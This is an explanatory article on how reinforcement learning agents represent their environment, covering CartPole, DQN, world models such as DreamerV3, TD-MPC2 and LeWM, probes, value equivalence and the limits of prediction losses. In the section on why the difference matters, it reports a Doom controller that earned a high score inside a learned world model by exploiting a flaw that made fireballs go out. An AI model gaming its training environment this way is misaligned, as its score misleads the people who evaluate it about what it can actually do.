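# Interpreting what reinforcement learning agents learn about their environment

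## What a reinforcement learning agent learns and where it is stored

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The designers supply the reward but don't tell the agent how its environment works. The agent acts many thousands of times, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights of its neural network to increase the reward. Whatever the agent learns about its environment is stored in those weights and in the activations they produce. Both are long lists of numbers that nobody designed for people to read.

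The usual small example is CartPole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a freely hinged pole on top of it from falling. A well-trained agent can do this for as long as the test runs. It may have learned something close to the equations of motion, or only a rule for when to push, since either can keep the pole up.

### The reinforcement learning loop

The common version of the task comes from Gymnasium, an open-source library of test environments, whose *Cart Pole* page sets out the rules. The environment state is the full set of facts that, with the agent's action, determines what happens next. In CartPole, the state is four numbers: the cart's position x, its velocity ẋ, the pole's angle θ and its angular velocity θ̇. The agent has two actions, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. Each episode begins with the pole almost upright, and every step earns a reward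 of +1. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps, so the highest possible score is 500.

At each step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward and another observation. In the general form of this loop given by Zhu (2026) in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, the next state depends on the current state and action, the observation depends on the current state, and the agent chooses each action based on its history of observations and actions. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy.

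A single reward carries almost no information in CartPole, since it is +1 whether the pole is steady or about to topple. Many agents therefore also learn a value function, the expected sum of future rewards from a state, with later rewards discounted. *Reinforcement Learning (DQN) Tutorial* (Paszke and Towers, 2017) uses a discount of 0.99, so a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by 0.99^k. The value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 if the pole never falls, and about 9.6 if only ten rewards remain. An accurate value estimate is therefore a single-number forecast of how long the pole will stay up.

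The tutorial's agent is a deep Q-network (DQN). The network takes in the four state variables, passes them through two hidden layers of 128 units each, and outputs the estimated values of pushing left and pushing right. The agent takes the action with the higher value, so it needs no separate policy network. The network has 17,410 adjustable parameters. After 600 training episodes, the agent should consistently reach 500 steps.

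### State and observation

In that tutorial, the observation is the whole state. An agent that works from a camera has less information, because one image shows where the cart and pole are but not how fast they are moving.

This matters for the choice of action, as a small calculation shows. *ReShap* (2026), a paper on turning trained policies into readable formulas, lists a linear decision boundary for a DQN agent on CartPole, obtained with an earlier method, SILVER:

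f = −0.5x − 0.687ẋ − 1.09θ − θ̇ − 0.018

The sign of f determines the direction of the push. Suppose the cart is at rest in the centre of the track and the pole is leaning by 0.05 radians, about three degrees. If the pole is rotating further over at 0.5 radians per second, f is −0.57. If it is rotating back towards upright at the same speed, f is +0.43. The two cases call for opposite pushes even though the cart's position and the pole's angle are the same in both.

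Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, measured how much velocity information remains in two agents trained on CartPole images. They used probes, which are small models trained on a network's frozen activations to predict a known fact about the environment. They expressed each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control trained on shuffled answers. The velocity error was 10 to 11% with three consecutive frames as input, but rose to about 130%, worse than the control, with one frame.

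The usual remedy is to give the agent information from earlier observations. CMI's *AML2021 Lecture20 DQN for Video Games* feeds its CartPole agent the difference between the current and previous screen images, so that a single input shows motion. Other agents stack several frames or keep a memory from step to step.

### Where knowledge of the environment can sit

An agent's weights stay fixed once training ends, so they can only store facts that stay true across episodes, such as how a pole responds to a push. Its activations change at every step and can store facts about the present moment, such as that the pole is leaning three degrees to the right.

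Several parts of the network can store what the agent learns. The encoder maps observations to a latent state, a vector of activations that represents the agent's situation. In an agent that sees images, the encoder has to extract the angle of the pole from thousands of pixel values. Some agents also have a recurrent memory, which carries activations forward from step to step. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists recurrent networks as a common choice when the agent sees only part of the state. Some agents have a latent dynamics model, which takes the current latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. The policy network turns the latent state into an action, and the value network turns it into an estimate of future reward. The weights of these two networks can also store a good deal of information about the environment. For example, a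 value network that assigns a low value to a fast-falling pole has in some sense learned that such a pole is hard to save.

Agents divide work among their components differently, which affects where an investigator should look for what they have learned. In David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 agent, a vision model compresses each image, a memory model predicts how the compressed images change, and a small controller picks the action. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) notes that the vision model has no access to the memory. Its output for one frame therefore cannot contain a velocity that the frame does not show, so an investigator would have to look for velocity in the memory model.

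*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) solves CartPole with separate networks for the policy and the value function. The value network makes learning faster and steadier, but it is not used to choose which way to push the cart. An investigator could therefore find a clear representation of the pole's physics in the value network and learn nothing about how the policy network selects actions.

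### Agents with and without a world model

A world model predicts how the environment changes in response to actions, and it can be explicit or implicit in an agent. The DQN agent above is model-free because it has no separate component for making these predictions. Its training data include the state that followed each action, but the algorithm uses that state only to improve the value estimates, and the network doesn't output a prediction of where the pole will be. A model-based agent has a separate world model, which it can use to plan or to generate simulated experience to train its policy.

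The idea dates back to at least 1990, when Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* paired a recurrent network that predicted the agent's future inputs with a second one that chose actions. He tested the pair on balancing a pole on a cart without velocity information. The best results came when an exact mathematical model replaced the learned one, with balancing times rising from about 25 steps to more than 1,000 in some trials. Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) brought the approach into modern deep learning by training a controller entirely inside the environment that its world model generated, then moving it to the real one. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trace the approach from there to Dreamer, which learns behaviour inside its own latent predictions, and MuZero, whose model predicts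 only the quantities that planning needs.

The line between model-based and model-free agents is not sharp. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) let an agent see the real environment only some of the time and filled the gaps with the output of an internal network. They trained this network and the policy together for reward, with no prediction objective. The agent still solved a harder version of CartPole, in which it must first swing the pole up, when it saw only one frame in ten, and the internal network had come to behave like a rough forward model. Freeman, Metz and Ha note that the two networks can equally be seen as a single large policy with model-free training. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider attribute to Richens and colleagues a theoretical argument that any sufficiently general goal-directed agent must implicitly learn a world model.

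Even when an agent clearly has a predictive model, that model may not cover the whole environment. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model of how the environment responds to any sequence of actions from a model of what happens when a particular agent acts in it. In their small example environment, the first kind of model needs infinitely many states because an action can be repeated without limit. The second kind needs only finitely many if the agent is a fixed controller that never repeats that action for long. Similarly, a competent pole-balancing agent never pushes right fifty times in a row, so a compact model learned from its behaviour might not cover what would happen if it did.

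### Three questions about understanding

The question of whether an agent understands its environment combines at least three others. Does the latent state encode the environment state, so that one could recover the positions and velocities from it? Does the agent correctly predict how the environment state will change? Does it use the encoded state, or the predictions, when it acts?

The answers can differ, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found when they compared two world-model agents. They trained both on the swing-up version of CartPole, using single images and the true velocities as input. TD-MPC2 learns its latent dynamics together with predictions of reward and value. LeWM learns its latent dynamics without any reward and afterwards picks actions by searching through predicted futures.

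| | TD-MPC2 | LeWM |
|---|---|---|
| Error in decoding velocity | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Match between predicted and actual latent states after 30 steps (R²) | 5.0% | 94.4% |
| Reward | 865 | 195 |

Both agents encoded the velocities well, unsurprisingly, since the experimenters had supplied them. LeWM predicted the next 30 steps accurately but failed at the task, while TD-MPC2 succeeded despite predicting those steps very badly.

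LeWM failed because swinging the pole up takes more than 30 steps, and its predictions are not accurate that far ahead. In a further test, the reward, value and policy networks were removed from TD-MPC2 models that had been trained from images. When these models planned with the latent dynamics model alone, their reward on CartPole dropped sharply, because the removed networks had been compensating for the poor dynamics. A good part of what TD-MPC2 had learned about swinging up a pole was therefore stored outside the latent dynamics model, the component called the world model.

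Freeman and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the task is only to balance the pole. Near the upright position, one matrix of coefficients describes the motion of the cart and pole. They choose a different matrix at random, work out which pushes would stabilise the system it describes, and apply the same rule to the real cart and pole. The pole stays up for a wide variety of matrices. They call the resulting world model "almost arbitrarily wrong". It gives no useful forecasts, and neither the length of the pole nor the mass of the cart can be read off it. They add that most real environments are less tolerant of such errors.

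### Indirect and direct evidence

Most of what researchers report about trained agents is only indirect evidence on these questions. During training they watch the loss, the gap between an output and its target that training reduces. Afterwards they look at the score. Both describe the network's output, and networks with quite different contents can produce the same output. *BASIL* (2025), a method that evolves policies in the form of short rules, shows how little a perfect score may require. Its best CartPole policy is a single rule with two conditions, one on the pole's angle and one on its angular velocity, and it earned the full 500 points in the test episodes. The DQN trained for comparison had over 30,000 parameters, but we cannot tell from the score whether they contain more information about poles than the rule does.

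Direct evidence comes from examining the network or altering it. Probes examine the network and provide evidence about whether the latent state encodes a given fact. They cannot show that the agent uses the fact, because activations can contain information that doesn't affect any action. Showing that requires an intervention, which deliberately changes an activation, weight or input to see how the output changes. Removing TD-MPC2's policy and value networks was a crude intervention.

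Interventions can also test a world model's predictions. *Recovered or Memorized?* (2026) nudged the latent state of world models trained on a swinging pendulum and compared the predicted effect with the effect of the same nudge in a simulator. A model that predicted no effect would have an error of 1. The standard model's error was 1.00 after 5 steps and 2.09 after 25, so its longer-range predictions were worse than predicting no effect. The nudges covered only one part of the latent space, which a linear method picked out, and the model might encode the right dynamics elsewhere or in a nonlinear form.

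### Why the difference matters

An agent can score well for reasons that stop holding when the situation changes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case from Ha and Schmidhuber's work with the video game Doom. A controller trained inside a world model of the game achieved a high score there, partly by moving in ways that made incoming fireballs go out, which does not happen in the real game. The controller had learned to exploit a flaw in the model, and its score inside the model did not reveal this. Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the generated environment noisier and less certain, which left the controller fewer flaws to exploit.

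The change of situation may also be a new task. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) trained agents on one Atari game and then moved them to another. Agents trained with DQN mostly learned the second game faster because they had played the first. Agents trained with PPO, a method that adjusts the policy directly, mostly gained nothing or did worse. The paper links this result to a difference in how the two methods represent the environment, which it also found in tasks that both methods solve. It describes the link to transfer as a correlation that still needs a causal test.

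## Why training does not settle how the environment is represented

Halvagal and colleagues found that networks trained with two different methods could solve the same task while representing it differently. This is possible because the loss depends mainly on a network's outputs, such as its value estimates, and puts few direct constraints on the activations that produce them.

### Arbitrary coordinates

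Suppose an agent's latent state consists of two numbers, a cart's position and velocity. When the cart is at position 2 with velocity −1, the latent state is (2, −1). The next layer multiplies these numbers by the weights (1, 0.5) and adds the results, which gives 1 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5.

A second agent instead stores the sum and the difference of position and velocity, so its latent state is (1, 3). With output weights of (0.75, 0.25), its output is also 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. The two agents' outputs match in every other state too, because 0.75(x + ẋ) + 0.25(x − ẋ) = x + 0.5ẋ, so they have the same loss on any data. But neither number in the second agent's latent state is the position, and someone who took the first number for the position would get 1 instead of 2.

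A network can mix its hidden activations in any way that the next layer can undo. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) gives the general rule for a two-layer linear network, in which a matrix W₁ turns the input into hidden activations and a matrix W₂ turns those into the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations but not the output, because Q⁻¹ cancels Q. In the cart example, the rows of Q are (1, 1) and (1, −1).

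Training the agent to predict the next state does not determine which coordinates it uses. If the cart coasts for one unit of time, its position goes from 2 to 1 and its velocity stays at −1. In the mixed coordinates, the sum and difference of position and velocity, the state goes from (1, 3) to (0, 2). A latent dynamics model can predict this exactly by computing the new sum as 1.5 × sum − 0.5 × difference and the new difference as 0.5 × sum + 0.5 × difference.

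Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that an exact world model stays exact under any invertible linear change of its latent coordinates, provided the encoder and the dynamics model change to match. Such a change can still affect planning, because many planners choose actions by how close the predicted latent state comes to the latent state of the goal. Suppose one goal differs from the current state by 1 unit of position and another by 2 units of velocity, so the first is closer. In an equally accurate model that expresses position in units a tenth as large, the distances become 10 and 2, and the second is closer.

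The mixing can also be nonlinear. An agent could store the position together with the velocity plus the square of the position, which gives (2, 3) for the same cart. Subtracting the square of the first number from the second recovers the velocity, but a single layer of output weights cannot do this, so the network needs further nonlinear layers. *SJEPA* (2026), a paper on world models with partly symbolic predictors, proves that prediction alone cannot distinguish one coordinate system from any other related to it by a one-to-one mapping. A model that uses the new coordinates can make the same predictions by mapping the latent state back to the original coordinates, applying the original transition and mapping the result forward again.

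Extra assumptions about the environment and the training objective can narrow the possible representations to ones that differ only by a rotation or reflection, as Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) show in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*. Such assumptions can even narrow them to ones that differ only in the order and signs of the individual variables, as in *DSReg* (2026).

### Facts spread over many units

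Real networks usually have far more units than there are facts to store. The DQN agent described earlier has 128 units in each hidden layer and only four state variables. Each unit can encode a different mixture of all four, in which case the position is represented only by a pattern across the layer. The units can also be reordered without changing the output, as long as their weights move with them, and a layer of 128 units has more than 10²¹⁵ possible orderings.

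ReLU units pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Braun and colleagues list several other changes to networks of these units that leave the output the same. One can double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weights, copy a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add units whose outgoing weights are zero. The activations of these added units can be anything.

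To show the extent of this freedom, they trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits. They then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce arbitrary representations. For linear networks, Braun and colleagues prove that neither good performance on new data nor resistance to noise in the inputs rules out arbitrary representations, but resistance to noise in the weights does. The networks that best withstand noisy weights have small hidden activations and small output weights, and in these networks the task determines which inputs have similar activations. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, also tends to favour small weights, which may be why trained networks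 often look more orderly than the task requires.

Even this constraint allows the activations to be rotated or reflected. Replacing position and velocity with their sum and difference is a reflection, apart from a scale factor of √2, so the units of a network with small weights need not correspond to position and velocity.

### Facts the task does not need

The mixtures above keep all the information about the cart, but an agent may also discard information without raising its loss. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) describes what a world model can get wrong without affecting the calculations an agent uses to plan.

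Their principle rests on the Bellman update, which estimates the value of a state from the next reward and the value of the state that follows. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state, the update is

T_π v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

where r is the reward, γ is the discount, s′ is the next state and E is the average over the policy's actions and their possible results. One can calculate the update with the real environment or with a model's predictions. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if both calculations give the same result for every policy and function in the set and for every state.

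Suppose a lamp beside the CartPole track is on with a probability of 70% at each step and has no effect on the cart or pole. Two states that differ only in the lamp are different states of the environment. But if the next state has a value of 50 whether the lamp is on or off, the Bellman update is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5 no matter what the model predicts about the lamp. The model can therefore merge the two states without changing the update.

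Adding a function to the set that equals 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off leaves only models in which the lamp is on with probability 70%. The update for this function is 1 + 0.99 × 0.7 = 1.693 in the real environment. A model in which the lamp is on half the time gives 1.495, so it is no longer acceptable. A model that has merged the two states also fails, because the function needs a different value in each.

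A less obvious case arises from CartPole's symmetry. Under an optimal policy, each state has the same value as its mirror image, so a model that always predicted the mirror image of the true next state would still give the right Bellman updates for the optimal value function. Adding the value function of a policy that always pushes right would expose the error. That push at first steadies a pole that leans right but topples one that leans left, so the two states have different values under this policy.

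Adding a policy or function to the set can only shrink the class of acceptable models. In an environment with four states and two actions, a model has 32 transition probabilities. Each pairing of a policy with a function supplies four equations, one per state, so two policies and four functions supply 32. Grimm and colleagues show that these equations determine the true transition probabilities if the policies and functions are sufficiently different from one another. The choice of policies matters because the equations do not constrain the transition probabilities for an action that no policy takes.

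Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) set a weaker requirement in *Proper Value Equivalence*. They accept a model if each policy in the set has the same value function in the model as in the environment. Many models can meet this requirement even if the set contains every possible policy. The lamp, for example, can behave in any way, since no policy's value depends on it. They prove that planning with any of these models still yields an optimal policy, and they relate the criterion to the loss that trains MuZero. One of the models they trained, for a grid of four rooms, includes many diagonal moves that are impossible in the real grid, but the values are still correct because the errors balance out.

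### Data the agent collects itself

Training constrains a representation only on the data the agent has collected, which depend on how the agent behaves. An untrained CartPole agent drops the pole constantly, so its early data contain many steep angles. As the agent improves, it keeps the pole close to upright, and steep angles become rare. *Deep SPI* (2025), which uses world models to improve policies safely, points out that one can be sure only of a model's average accuracy on its training data. Some regions of the environment may hardly appear in those data.

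*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on 31 tasks with DreamerV3, a version of the Dreamer agent. One agent collected its own data. A second learned from the first agent's complete data. A third received the same data in the same order as the first and differed from it only in its random starting weights.

In a simple maze, only the first agent reached the goal. The places along its route had a median of 650 visits in the training data, compared with 54.5 for the second agent's route and 37 for the third's. The other two agents wandered into places that the first had rarely visited, where their world models had high losses. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of self-correction. If an agent's model wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, the agent tends to go there, and the new data correct the model. An agent that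 learns from another's data can't correct its model this way. An agent that collects its own data therefore has a more accurate model along its own routes, but those data provide little evidence about the rest of the environment. Adding data from exploration reduced the problem.

The data also affect how the encoder represents the state. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a robot arm with two joints. When they sampled the joint angles from a normal distribution, a linear function of the angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the latent state. When the images came from an agent pursuing goals with the same arm, a linear function never explained more than 50%. Linear maps could still recover a single angle fairly well, with an R² of up to 0.87, so much of the information was still present, but in a less convenient form. The two datasets differed in several ways, and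 the experiment does not separate the effects of those differences.

An agent's own behaviour can make an important fact redundant. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents in a maze with a green goal and a purple goal. A signal shown only at the start indicates which goal is correct. A trained agent takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, so its location along the way reveals what the signal was. The agent can then forget the signal without losing any reward.

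Suau and colleagues then added ice that made the agents slide from one path to the other. The agents could no longer choose the correct goal, so their scores dropped. Every position they slid into was also reachable in the original maze, so the ice exposed a gap in what they had learned about that maze. An agent that moved at random would have needed both the signal and its own location to predict the reward. The follow-up *Breaking Habits* (2025) cites five earlier studies that report the same effect.

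### Facts held in memory

An agent that does remember the signal doesn't have to store it in the same place for the whole episode. Suppose a network has to hold the number 5 for three steps, and its output depends only on the first of three memory units. One network could keep its activations at (5, 0, 0) throughout. Another could go from (0, 0, 5) to (0, 5, 0) to (5, 0, 0). Both output 5 at the third step, which is all the task requires. But a probe trained on the second network's first step would rely on the third unit, which is at 0 when the network outputs its answer.

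Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, analyse a task of this kind, in which a recurrent network must reproduce a number after a delay. With a penalty on large weights, the best solution keeps the number in a single persistent direction of the activations. With a penalty on total activity instead, the best solutions pass the number through many perpendicular directions in sequence. The signal carrying it grows along the way and reaches full strength only when the output is due.

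In such a chain, the early directions can alter the output considerably even though they account for little of the variation in the network's activity. The signal is tiny near the start of the chain, but a small change there grows as it passes along. Researchers often simplify recordings of a network by keeping only the directions that vary most, which here would discard some of the directions that most affect the output.

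Standard training tends towards the persistent solution, at least in this simple task, where Qian and Pehlevan show that gradient descent finds it when the initial weights are small. The chain is also more sensitive to noise. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) obtained other solutions by penalising each new network for resembling the previous ones. On several standard tasks from neuroscience, the resulting networks kept information in patterns that changed over time and encoded it less linearly. Despite their unusual representations, some did better than ordinary networks under difficult new conditions.

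### Accuracy and internal structure in a sorting task

*Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model for a Simple Sorting Task* (Bhalla, Fan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much representations varied across 475 agents trained to put six or eight numbers in order by swapping neighbours. Each agent received a reward of 1 for completing the sort and lost 0.001 for each swap that did not complete it. It saw the numbers only as arbitrary symbols, so it had to learn from the rewards which symbols stood for larger numbers.

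The agents were small transformers, the type of network used in language models, trained with PPO. The experiments mainly varied the embedding dimension, the length of the vector that represents each symbol, from 2 to 128. A transformer assigns attention weights to the items in its input, which determine how much each item contributes to the result. Bhalla and colleagues noticed that the last row of these weights often followed the order of the numbers, with larger numbers getting larger weights. The agents also tended to swap the two neighbours whose weights differed most.

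They measured how closely each agent fitted this description. One measure was the share of all pairs of numbers that the attention weights put in the right order, which would be about 50% by chance. Another was how often the agent's swap matched the largest gap between neighbouring weights.

| | Six numbers | Eight numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Possible starting orders | 720 | 40,320 |
| Agents with perfect accuracy (dimension above 16) | 99.2% | 37.4% |
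| Pairs in the right order (dimension of about 30 or more) | 87% | 78% |
| Swaps at the largest gap | 76.2% | 76.8% |
| Swaps at one of the two largest gaps | 94.0% | 92.5% |

For eight numbers, the last three rows include only agents with high accuracy, because many of the others never learned the task properly.

With six numbers and the longest training, average accuracy was close to 100% at an embedding dimension of about 6. But the share of correctly ordered pairs, which was near 50% in the smallest agents, kept rising up to a dimension of about 30. The match between swaps and gaps improved over a similar range. Accuracy therefore did not reflect a substantial change inside the agents. Agents with small embeddings were also more likely to fix the most obviously misplaced neighbours even when the sort required a different swap, which suggests they lacked a clear representation of the overall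 order.

The study calls the larger agents' representations more faithful, but its measures test only whether the last row of attention weights follows the order of the numbers. An agent with a low score might still encode the order elsewhere or in mixed coordinates, as in the cart example. The proposed rule also fails to predict about a quarter of the swaps, and the evidence for it is a correlation, since the experimenters did not alter the attention weights to see whether the swaps changed. The networks had only one or two layers, so the dimensions at which the measures level off may not apply to larger agents.

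### When leaving facts out is an advantage

A good representation should arguably leave out irrelevant facts, because an agent with limited capacity can put that capacity to better use than modelling a lamp that doesn't affect its task. Experiments by Grimm and colleagues support this. They compared value-equivalent models with models trained to predict every transition as well as possible, using data from random actions. The value-equivalent models led to better policies in a four-room grid, a ball-catching game and CartPole. In the first two, the advantage was particularly large when the models had little capacity.

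The objection holds if the reward stays the same and the model gives correct values for all the policies that the agent might need. *Proper Value Equivalence* guarantees optimal planning only if the values are correct for every deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in a given state. A policy left out of that set could be the only optimal one, and the model might undervalue it. In practice, agents learn from far fewer policies. The agents in the maze had left out a fact that was irrelevant only while they kept to their usual paths.

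A new reward can also make a previously irrelevant fact relevant. If the CartPole agent started to earn points for pushing only when the lamp was on, an agent that had merged the two lamp states would have to learn to tell them apart. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a general pattern in which two networks that retain the same information about a task can differ in everything the task does not require. More detailed tasks leave less room for such differences, which are ruled out only when the task is to reconstruct the entire input.

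The omissions also matter to people who want to learn about the environment from the agent, or to predict what the agent will do. The model of the four rooms is good enough to find the best policy, but someone who used it to predict the agent's route would expect diagonal moves that the agent cannot make.

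## What prediction losses say about an agent's knowledge

Prediction loss is the most readily available evidence about a world model. The meaning of a low loss depends on what the model predicts, which is usually the next environment state, an image or the next latent state.

### Next-state likelihood

Some models receive the environment state directly and output a probability distribution over the next state. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual objective, which is to choose the weights θ that maximise

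Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a)

over all recorded transitions from a state s, under an action a, to the next state s′. The loss is the negative of this sum. For a single variable, such as the pole's angular velocity, the model might output the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution. The loss for one transition is then

(s′ − μ)² / 2σ² + log σ + constant

The first part penalises errors that are large compared with the model's predicted uncertainty, and the second penalises vague predictions. Overconfidence can raise the loss far more than vagueness does. For example, if the prediction is off by 0.1, the loss without the constant is −1.8 when σ is 0.1, about 0 when σ is 1, and 45 when σ is 0.01.

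A low loss is good evidence that the model accurately predicts transitions like the tested ones, with about the right uncertainty. One can also check the error on each named variable. But the total loss has no absolute meaning, because it depends on the units. Recording the cart's position in centimetres instead of metres raises it by log 100, or about 4.6, for the same predictions.

### Image reconstruction

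An agent that works from images may have a decoder, a network that turns the latent state back into an image. The reconstruction loss is typically the average squared difference between the N pixel values of the real image x and those of the redrawn image x̂:

(1/N) Σ (x_p − x̂_p)²

A low reconstruction loss shows that the latent state contains most of the information that determines pixel brightness. It does not show that the model can predict the next image, because the encoder has usually just received the image that the decoder reconstructs. The latent state may also omit parts of the picture that never change, such as the track under the cart, because the decoder's weights can store them.

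### Latent prediction

Other models predict the next latent state and do not redraw images at all. One of them is LeWM, which predicted the swing-up task well but failed to solve it. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, define its prediction loss as

‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

where zₜ₊₁ is the encoder's output for the next image and ẑₜ₊₁ is the prediction from the current latent state and action. A low value shows that the encoder and the latent dynamics model agree one step ahead. Unlike a pixel or a velocity, however, the target comes from the network itself, so training can reduce the loss by changing the target. If both components scale their outputs down to a tenth, the loss drops to a hundredth and the model has learned nothing.

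A prediction loss is easier to interpret when compared with that of a simple baseline. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) compared LeWM with a baseline that predicts no movement on TwoRoom, a task in which a point moves between two rooms through a door. The published model's error was 0.41 times the baseline's when Singh scaled the images as in training, but 5.1 times with raw pixel values.

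A reported loss can itself be wrong. In Singh's version of LeWM, a layer that rescales activations using stored averages inflated the loss on held-out data by a factor of up to 300. In three training runs, this concealed a training loss that was flat or falling.

### How three agents combine the losses

| Term in the world model's loss | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction | Yes | No | No |
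| Latent prediction | Yes, between distributions | Yes, squared distance | Yes, squared distance |
| Reward prediction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Value prediction | No | Yes | No |
| Other | Whether the episode continues | None | A term that keeps latent states varied |

DreamerV3's latent state is partly random, so Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, compare two probability distributions over it. The encoder produces one using the new image, and the other is a prediction made without that image. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. One loss term, with a weight of 1, trains the prediction to match the encoder's output. Another, with a weight of 0.1, trains the encoder to make its output easier to predict. Both terms have a minimum of 1 nat (about 1.44 bits),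 so a reported value of 1 shows only that the divergence is at most 1 nat.

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) left reconstruction out of *TD-MPC2* because predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and does not necessarily improve control. They wanted a model that predicts the outcomes of actions. DreamerV3, by contrast, relies on reconstruction. Hafner and colleagues stopped different losses from shaping its representation on 14 tasks and found that performance depended mainly on reconstruction and much less on reward and value prediction.

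### Small objects in large images

Suppose a white ball covers four pixels of a black 64 × 64 image, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A model that reproduces everything except the ball has a mean squared error of 4/4,096, or about 0.001. A model that draws the ball in the right place but is off by 0.04 in every pixel has an error of 0.04², or 0.0016, so it scores worse than the model that leaves out the ball.

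Leaving the ball out also produces a smaller error than drawing it in the wrong place, which makes four pixels too dark and four others too bright. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of ten separate places, the prediction with the lowest expected error shows a ball at a tenth of full brightness in each place. *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026) describes this tendency to predict a blurry average as a long-standing problem of predictors trained on pixels. Models trained on latent states can lose objects too. In one of the paper's examples, an object disappeared while a robot arm was carrying it and reappeared only in the basket.

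*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) reports that the ball in Pong is so small that it barely affects a standard reconstruction loss. An agent playing from the reconstructed images scored much lower than one playing from the real ones. A larger network can help. In *Drama* (2024), the smallest model often omitted the ball from its predicted images of Breakout, while a larger one mostly kept it.

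In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the world models of five agents, including DreamerV3. They froze each model and let a separately trained policy play inside it. Balls disappeared, changed direction for no reason or passed through paddles incorrectly. New policies trained entirely inside the frozen models scored 15 to 40 points lower in the real game than the agents' own policies, on a scale from −21 to 21.

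To test whether the loss was partly responsible, they added a term that averages the squared error over only the ball's pixels. In the example above, this term is 1 for the model that lost the ball and 0.0016 for the other, which reverses the ranking. For four of the five models, the new term raised the scores of policies trained inside them by 6 to 12 points, though all the scores remained far below 21. The scores may overstate the benefit because Lu and colleagues also used them to choose the term's weight. The fifth model's main fault was its poor response to actions, which a better picture of the ball doesn't fix.

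### Collapse

Latent prediction has a trivial solution, which researchers call representation collapse. If the encoder maps every image to the same vector, the dynamics model can output that vector every time and the loss is exactly zero. The latent state then contains no information about the cart or the pole.

LeWM guards against a constant latent state with a second loss term, SIGReg, which projects a batch of latent states onto 1,024 random directions and tests whether the values along each direction follow a standard normal distribution. A constant latent state would fail every test. TD-MPC2 treats the target as fixed when it calculates weight updates, so the encoder isn't trained to move the target closer to the prediction. Its reward and value terms also require the latent state to retain the information needed to predict reward and value. DreamerV3 reconstructs images from its latent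 state, which would be impossible if that state stayed constant while the images changed.

These measures keep the latent states varied, but the variation may not reflect the facts an investigator wants to find. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) cites several studies in which latent prediction favoured slow or easily predicted features over ones the task required.

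### Reconstruction and latent prediction compared

Scardecchia and Yang first compared the two approaches on artificial observations of 102 numbers. Two formed a signal that changed by exactly the chosen action, and the other 100 were new random noise at every step. Training an encoder for reconstruction did not favour the signal over the noise, since omitting the signal caused only about 2% of the possible error. The encoder retained the signal only when the latent state was nearly as large as the observation.

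An encoder trained only to make the next latent state recognisable among alternatives kept the signal and discarded most of the noise. Its errors on the signal and on the next latent state were about a hundredth of those of an encoder trained to reconstruct the observation, but it could barely reconstruct the observation itself. An encoder trained on both losses reconstructed the observation nearly as well as one trained on reconstruction alone, and its error on the next latent state was almost 50 times lower.

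They then trained several versions of an encoder and decoder on videos of robot arms until all had the same reconstruction error, and trained the same kind of world model on each. Adding latent prediction to the encoder's training reduced the world model's pixel error by 3.0% on familiar set-ups, 14.0% on unfamiliar ones and 9.7% at the end of long rollouts. Adding a loss for predicting future pixels barely helped. The encoders' latent states therefore differed in how easy they were to predict, even though the reconstruction losses were equal.

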